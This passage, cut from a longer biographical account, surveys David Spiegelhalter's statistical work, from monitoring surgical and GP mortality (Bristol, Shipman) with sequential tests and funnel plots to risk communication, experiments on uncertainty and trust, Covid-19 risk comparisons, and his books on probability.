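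Bad records could have produced a false difference, so the team checked one source against another. They linked the hospital data to death registrations and found that deaths in hospital had been recorded surprisingly accurately. The surgeons' register also showed high mortality at Bristol from at least 1988. Elsewhere, the death rate for these operations on babies fell from 21% in 1984–87 to 12% in 1991–95, but Bristol showed no such improvement. The team concluded that the gap was too large for chance or poor recording to explain, but admitted that they could have detected only a gross failure. If Bristol's death rate had been 50% higher than elsewhere instead of 100% higher, they would have struggled to rule out an innocent explanation.

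The figures did not show who or what was at fault. Bristol's relatively low number of operations accounted for only a small part of the excess. About a quarter was associated with an unusual cluster of operations just before children's first birthdays, apparently the result of delays at Bristol. The report warned against blaming individual surgeons and recommended examining the whole system, from diagnosis to discharge. Reviewers who separately examined case notes judged that about 30% of the children had received less than adequate care, but nobody had reviewed other hospitals' notes in the same way.

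### Could the figures have exposed Harold Shipman?

Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered about 215 patients, most of them elderly women. Spiegelhalter joined the statistical team at the public inquiry into the murders. The excess of deaths in Shipman's practice is enormous in hindsight, but a monitoring system would have had to detect it while it was still small.

Running an ordinary significance test every year would not do, because an innocent doctor would eventually fail one by bad luck. Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, used a method that allows for repeated looks. It compares two explanations of the data, such as a normal death rate and a doubled one. If O is the number of deaths observed in a year and E the number expected after risk adjustment, the year adds

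O × log(2) − E

to a running score. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so adding up the years does the same job as multiplying the odds in a medical diagnosis.

If 16 of a doctor's patients die each year when 10 deaths are expected, the score rises by 16 × 0.693 − 10 = 1.09 a year. An alarm line at 4.6 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 100 to 1, and a doctor with a normal death rate has roughly a 1% chance of ever crossing it. The first doctor's score reaches 4.36 after four years and crosses the line in the fifth. With exactly 10 deaths a year, the score would fall by about 3 points annually.

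When the team applied the test to Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, it raised the alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the source of the data and the comparison group. An alarm in 1985 might have prevented most of the murders, while one in 1997 would have come shortly before his arrest. In his 2024 statement, Spiegelhalter mentioned only the earlier date, saying that an alarm after about 40 deaths could possibly have saved more than 200 victims. That number looks high, because Shipman murdered about 215 people in total and had already killed some of them by then.

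The comparison group matters because it sets the expected number of deaths. If that number were 11.1 a year in the example instead of 10, the score would stay almost level and might never reach the alarm line. A monitoring team would have had to choose the comparison group, the size of increase to look for and the alarm line without knowing that there was a murderer.

A system that monitored Shipman would also have had to monitor every other doctor. If one of about 27,000 family doctors were a murderer, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 270 innocent doctors, so any flagged doctor would almost certainly be innocent. Raising the threshold to 13.8 cuts the chance of a false alarm to about one in a million, but the doctor with 16 deaths a year would then not be flagged until the thirteenth year. Shipman had so many excess deaths that his score eventually passed even that threshold.

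A higher alarm threshold can't remove alarms that have an innocent cause other than chance. A doctor who looks after a nursing home may have a genuinely high death rate, and the score will keep climbing unless the risk adjustment allows for it. According to *Shipman repeat*, a news report on a pilot study by Paul Aylin's team at Imperial College London, 33 of 1,009 family doctors crossed the threshold. The researchers thought that poor data and patients in nursing homes or hospices explained most of the additional alarms. At the same rate, a national system would flag almost 900 doctors. That might be manageable if each alarm led to a discreet check of the records, but police inquiries on that scale would be disastrous.

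The 2003 paper also tested the Bristol data and showed that the alarm could have been raised after the surgeons' register published its 1991 figures. In the third example, the performance of a London team of adult heart surgeons did not differ significantly from what was expected.

### Funnel plots instead of league tables

Newspapers and governments often prefer to rank hospitals, but a ranking always puts some hospital last. If 20 equally good hospitals each had 100 patients and a true death rate of 10%, chance alone would typically produce recorded death rates ranging from about 4% to about 16%. A league table would make this look like a fourfold difference in safety.

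*Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (2001), an article in the *Lancet*, urged health services to learn from manufacturers, who had long used charts to separate ordinary variation from a real fault. The funnel plot, which Spiegelhalter helped establish in British health care, applies this idea to comparisons between hospitals. It puts the number of cases along the bottom and the death rate up the side, with a horizontal line at the target. Curved limits show how far chance could plausibly carry a hospital that is exactly on target. For a target rate p and n cases, the 95% limits are approximately

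p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a target death rate of 10%, the funnel's limits run from about 4% to 16% for a hospital with 100 cases and from 7% to 13% for one with 400. A death rate of 15% is therefore unremarkable in the smaller hospital but a reason to investigate the larger one. The plot does not rank the hospitals, and the many inside the funnel have no meaningful order.

Falling outside the limits doesn't prove that a hospital is unusually good or bad. One on-target hospital in 20 will do so by chance, and hospitals usually differ in ways that risk adjustment misses. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (2011), a read paper that Spiegelhalter wrote with Olivia Grigg and others, allows for this extra variation, known as overdispersion. If hospitals' results are spread 1.5 times as widely as chance predicts, for example, the limits for 100 cases widen to between 1% and 19%.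 This adjustment prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide real differences in quality by treating them as background variation.

Funnel plots have played a part in some contentious decisions. Spiegelhalter sat on the 2010 review of children's heart surgery in Oxford, after which surgery there stopped, according to *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study for the REF, the UK's assessment of university research. In 2013 he helped reanalyse the figures for Leeds General Infirmary after its children's heart unit closed temporarily, and drew funnel plots of the revised data. He also worked on explaining results like these to parents.

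### Monitoring today

In 2007, Spiegelhalter helped set up a system that the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, used to monitor thousands of mortality indicators and alert staff to possible problems. It was paused at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and in January 2024 he understood that it had not restarted. At that time, PICANet, which monitors children's intensive care, still used the sequential test from the Shipman work. Each unit follows its own results, and a central team also checks them. Spiegelhalter considers outside scrutiny essential because hospital units are capable of "considerable self-deception" about emerging problems.

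He gave this account to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining events at the Countess of Chester Hospital, where Lucy Letby, a nurse convicted of murdering babies, worked. He suggested running a new maternity monitoring system on the hospital's old records, starting five years before she joined and continuing after she left. This would be a fairer test than looking only at the period already under suspicion.

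That system was then still in development. It followed Bill Kirkup's investigation into maternity care in East Kent, which called for measures that could distinguish "signals among noise" and for every unit to use them. In a 2025 paper, Spiegelhalter, Kirkup and two colleagues described a maternity outcome signal system designed to improve critical outcomes for babies born at term.

The Infected Blood Inquiry had no reliable count of the victims. Many patients caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions before the UK began screening donations for the virus in September 1991, and some died without being tested. Spiegelhalter was on the team that modelled how many people had caught it this way between 1970 and 1991, and published the work in 2024. One co-author, Stephen Evans, had worked with him on the Bristol data more than twenty years earlier.

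## How did he try to improve public understanding of risk?

In 2007 the Winton Charitable Foundation, set up by the investment manager David Harding, gave Cambridge £3.3 million for a permanent chair in the public understanding of risk. Spiegelhalter was its first holder. He ran a website called Understanding Uncertainty with a small team that included Mike Pearson, who made animations. By his own count, Spiegelhalter has given more than 500 talks since then. He presented the BBC documentary *Tails You Win* (2012) and co-presented *Climate Change by Numbers* (2015). He also appeared as "Professor Risk" on the obstacle-course show *Winter Wipeout*, where he came seventh and had his largest audience, about 8 million people.

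Harding's foundation also paid for the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, which Spiegelhalter chaired from 2016 until 2023. Its psychologists ran experiments to test whether explanations of risk worked. Its staff also built tools, including an interface for Predict, which estimates survival after breast cancer surgery and had about 30,000 users a month by 2018. The Centre wrote in *How have Covid-19 fatalities compared with other causes of death?* that its policy was "only to inform people, not to persuade them". The Centre has closed, but his former professorship continues as the Harding Professorship of Statistics in Public Life.

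### Putting a risk in proportion

Spiegelhalter's best-known example is the bacon sandwich. Eating one every day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 20%. This is a relative risk, which sounds alarming but doesn't show how common the cancer is. In absolute terms, about 5 in 100 people get bowel cancer at some point in their lives. If all 100 ate bacon every day for life, about 6 would get it, which is one extra case.

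Both figures are correct, and which matters more depends on whether the concern is one person or a whole population. One extra case per 100 people may not persuade an individual to give up bacon, but among 10 million daily bacon eaters it would mean 100,000 extra cancers.

In *Trust in numbers* (2017), his presidential address to the Royal Statistical Society, Spiegelhalter criticized a headline warning that binge-watching television "could kill you". The study behind it found that people who watched more than five hours a night were 2.5 times as likely to die of a blood clot in the lung as those who watched less than two and a half hours. But only 13 such deaths occurred in 158,000 person-years of heavy viewing, so a person could expect to watch that much television for about 12,000 years before dying this way.

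For sudden dangers he popularised the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, which the American decision analyst Ronald Howard had invented. A skydive carries a risk of about 7 micromorts. Based on the death counts in Spiegelhalter's 2020 *BMJ* article, *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, people in England and Wales face an average of about 24 micromorts a day from all causes in normal times, so a jump is about as risky as seven hours of ordinary life. But older people account for most of that average. People aged 15 to 24 face only about 0.8 a day, so for them a jump is as risky as more than a week of ordinary life.

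Micromorts don't suit habits such as smoking, which cause harm over decades, so Spiegelhalter devised the microlife for them. A microlife is half an hour of life expectancy, or about a millionth of the 57 years from age 22 to 79. A lifelong habit that shortens life by a year takes away about 17,500 half-hours over the 20,800 days in that period, or roughly one microlife a day. A smoker who loses ten years is losing more than eight a day. These losses add up over time, whereas a skydiver who lands safely has lost no life expectancy from the jump.

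But a microlife is an average. Some smokers lose thirty years and others lose none, and nobody can tell how much a particular cigarette shortened a smoker's life. The calculation is also valid only if the habit causes the harm. If people who eat a lot of bacon also exercise less, some of their lost time is due to the lack of exercise, and giving up bacon won't recover it.

In *How old are you, really?*, Spiegelhalter (2016) discussed the related idea of "effective age" as a way to express long-term risks. From age 35, the annual risk of death rises by about 10% with each year. Someone whose risk is 50% above average for their age therefore has the average risk of someone about four years older.

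In a trial of over 3,000 people, those told their "heart age" had reduced their risk of heart disease more after a year than those given a conventional risk score. But when Spiegelhalter's team adapted an existing model into a public heart-age calculator, 2.9 million people used it in three days and many were furious. The calculator gave nearly everyone a heart age above their actual age. It had no question about exercise, because the family doctors' records behind it did not include fitness. In his 2018 talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, Spiegelhalter quoted a mathematics professor who called the results "just a load of random numbers".

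### Trust and trustworthiness

Clear numbers don't help people who don't believe them. In his 2017 address, Spiegelhalter adopted the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that organisations should aim to be trustworthy rather than to gain more trust, since swindlers also want to be trusted. Being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable, and giving people the evidence to check this.

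How much people trust a source can differ from how trustworthy it is. In a survey of 1,500 British adults that Spiegelhalter cited, 59% largely or completely trusted university scientists on medical research, but only 32% trusted scientists at drug companies. He thought the company scientists' analyses were arguably more trustworthy, because regulators make them specify their methods in advance.

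He described statistical evidence as passing from researchers through press offices and journalists to the public, along a pipeline that could distort it at every stage. For example, a Swedish study reported an association between higher social position and a type of brain tumour. The press release emphasised education, and the *Daily Mirror* told readers that going to university increased their risk. An analysis of 462 British university press releases had found exaggerated advice in 40% of them, although journalists often get the blame for such stories. Spiegelhalter said that in his "darkest moods" he took the mere fact that a statistical claim had reached him as a reason to disbelieve it.

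His remedies included training journalists, encouraging outsiders to criticise bad statistics in public, and keeping descriptions of evidence separate from policy recommendations. The society was also campaigning to stop ministers and officials from seeing official statistics before everyone else. At the time, 114 people had early access to the employment figures. That access ended on 1 July 2017, three days after his speech.

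O'Neill's approach depends on people being willing to check. Spiegelhalter called this "slow trust" and contrasted it with "fast trust", a gut feeling about whether the speaker is on their side. He had some evidence that good information can correct false beliefs, but he left open how far people can be moved from one kind of trust to the other.

*Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020) applies the test of trustworthiness to computer programs that help make decisions in medicine and criminal justice. Spiegelhalter separated claims made *about* an algorithm, such as a developer's figure for its accuracy, from claims made *by* it, such as a diagnosis. He proposed checking them in four phases modelled on drug testing: tests on stored cases, comparison with human experts, controlled trials in real use, and monitoring afterwards. In a 2018 talk, he gave an example that shows why accuracy on stored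 cases isn't enough. In a trial with more than 5,000 patients, a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain was right only 64% of the time and almost never corrected a doctor's mistake. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, hospital admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. This was apparently because the computer and the forms used with it together encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis.

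### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An honest statistician has to say how uncertain a figure is, but many officials and scientists fear that doing so makes them look incompetent. Earlier evidence on this was mixed. In several studies reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

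In four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, Spiegelhalter and three colleagues tested how communicating uncertainty affects trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports these experiments and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, global warming or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

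| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal warning clearly reduced trust in the number and slightly reduced trust in the writers. The range had no statistically significant effect on either.

In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not change how uncertain people thought the figure was, so they may have noticed the range but not its width. The third compared eight formats. Adding the word "estimated" had no effect, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. The fourth used a nationally representative sample and a more divisive subject, migration from the EU. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but uncertainty did not affect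 them differently from anyone else.

When the researchers pooled the four experiments, numerical ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and verbal warnings reduced it by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source.

The BBC News test used a real story about unemployment on 15 October 2019. Each visitor saw one of three versions at random, which gave the rate as 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered the survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians no less. The respondents had chosen to take part, about three-quarters had degrees, and most already thought well of the statisticians.

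The comparison between numbers and words isn't entirely fair, because the phrase "somewhat higher or lower" is also vaguer than a range. More precise wording might have done better. Openness about uncertainty did not increase trust in any of the experiments. The case for giving a range is that it is honest and reduces trust very little. Winton Centre colleagues later found much the same in a survey experiment with 10,519 people, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023). A range around Covid-19 figures may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

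However, a range can be narrow even when the data behind it are poor. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) studied how people respond to information about the quality of the evidence. In the first of three experiments, in April 2020, 1,942 people in the UK read that an estimated 8 in every 100 people who tested positive for Covid-19 would die. Some also read that the evidence was of uncertain quality, because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. With either explanation, people trusted the figure less and were less willing to base decisions on it. Across all three experiments, with 6,489 participants, a label of "high quality" made no significant difference compared with no label, while "low" and "uncertain" both reduced trust.

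These results are less comforting than the findings on numerical ranges but don't contradict them. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern for evidence that eye protection prevents Covid-19, in two experiments with 2,140 Americans in September and October 2020. People who saw no label responded as if the evidence were good. In one of the two experiments, those who saw "low quality" were also less likely to say they would wear eye protection. A health official who wants people to wear it therefore has a reason to leave the label out. O'Neill's standard still requires the official to include it, because people should trust a claim less when the evidence for it is weak.

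### Covid-19

In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated how likely people of different ages were to die if they caught COVID-19. Spiegelhalter noticed that the figures were close to each age group's normal risk of dying within a year. In a Science Media Centre *expert comment on individual and population risk of COVID-19*, he said that catching the virus was like cramming a year's worth of risk into a few weeks.

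He checked this with a simple comparison. The Imperial team expected about 510,000 deaths in the UK if 80% of people caught the virus, which implies about 637,500 if everyone did. That is close to the roughly 616,000 deaths the UK normally has in a year.

Unfortunately, some people took him to mean that the virus added nothing to the year's risk. In fact it roughly doubled it, as Spiegelhalter explained in the *BMJ* that September. If the normal risk is p and the risk from the virus is also p, and the two are independent, the chance of dying from one or the other is

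1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

With p at 1%, that gives 1.99%. For a very frail person with p at 60%, it gives 84% rather than double the risk, since a probability can't exceed 100%. The two risks may not be independent, because surviving the virus could leave someone weaker.

By then, better estimates showed that infection carried rather more than a year's normal risk of death for people over 55 and less for younger people. He also calculated the risk people had faced during the first 16 weeks, whether or not they caught the virus. Of those aged 65 to 74 in England and Wales, 1 in 807 died with Covid-19 on the death certificate, equivalent to 31 extra days of normal risk. Among more than 7 million children aged 5 to 14 there were three such deaths, equivalent to about two extra days.

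Normal risk adjusts for age, which makes it more informative than a single national death rate. But few people know their normal risk. The figures are averages raised by the chronically ill, so most healthy people faced a much lower risk. Spiegelhalter pointed out that the figures also leave out long illness and the danger of infecting someone else.

His other main difficulty was with politicians. In *Coronavirus deaths*, published in the *Guardian* on 30 April 2020, he warned against league tables of national death tolls because countries counted deaths differently. According to the *Independent*'s *Coronavirus*, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, cited the article as showing that such comparisons were a "fruitless exercise". On 6 May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, also cited Spiegelhalter when the opposition leader asked about the UK's high death toll. That evening Spiegelhalter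 posted a "polite request" for Johnson to stop. He wrote that he had objected only to detailed league tables, and that "of course" the UK should be studying other countries to learn why its numbers were high.

The ministers' reading had some basis in the article, which said that the figures were "not reliable indicators for comparing the absolute levels". Spiegelhalter accepted part of the blame. According to Research Professional News' *David Spiegelhalter says mortality data between some countries can be made*, he told a committee of MPs that he hadn't made clear that the very low death rates in countries such as Germany, Norway and Portugal reflected a real difference. He also told them it was "extraordinary" that nobody yet knew how many people in the UK had had the virus.

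### The books

*The Norm Chronicles* (2013), written with the journalist Michael Blastland, follows the average Norm, the anxious Prudence and the reckless Kelvin brothers through life's dangers. It argues that because statistics describe groups and people live by stories, even a correct number may not help anyone decide what to do. *Sex by Numbers* (2015) grades statistics about sexual behaviour by how reliable they are, since a careful random survey and a magazine questionnaire can produce equally precise percentages.

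*The Art of Statistics* (2019) starts from questions instead of formulas, such as who was the luckiest person on the Titanic. The book's answer is Karl Dahl, a third-class passenger whose survival was the hardest to predict with Spiegelhalter's statistical models. The book treats calculation as one step in a process that also includes defining a problem, planning, collecting data and drawing a conclusion. *Covid by Numbers* (2021), written with Anthony Masters, applies the same approach to the pandemic, where even the number of deaths depended on what counted as a Covid-19 death.

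In *The Art of Uncertainty* (2024), Spiegelhalter defends a milder version of Bruno de Finetti's view, arguing that probability mostly does not exist outside our judgement. For example, before a coin is tossed, everyone in the room gives heads a 50% probability. If the tosser then looks at the result and hides it, the tosser's probability becomes 0% or 100%, while everyone else's stays at 50% for the same coin. Spiegelhalter concludes that the probability depends on the person and what that person knows. He allows a possible exception for subatomic particles, whose behaviour may be truly random.

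The American philosopher David Lewis had answered de Finetti's version of this claim. Lewis agreed that people have degrees of belief, but argued in 1980 that there are also objective chances, and that many of our beliefs are about them. Someone who wonders whether a coin is biased seems to be wondering about the coin, and a thousand tosses would largely settle the question.

Spiegelhalter's reply relies on a theorem by de Finetti. De Finetti proved that if someone thinks the order of heads and tails carries no information, however long the tossing goes on, their beliefs must have the same mathematical form as those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Spiegelhalter can therefore use the ordinary mathematics of chance without believing that chances are real. But the theorem only shows that the calculations don't require objective chance, so it doesn't refute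 Lewis's claim, which was about the world.
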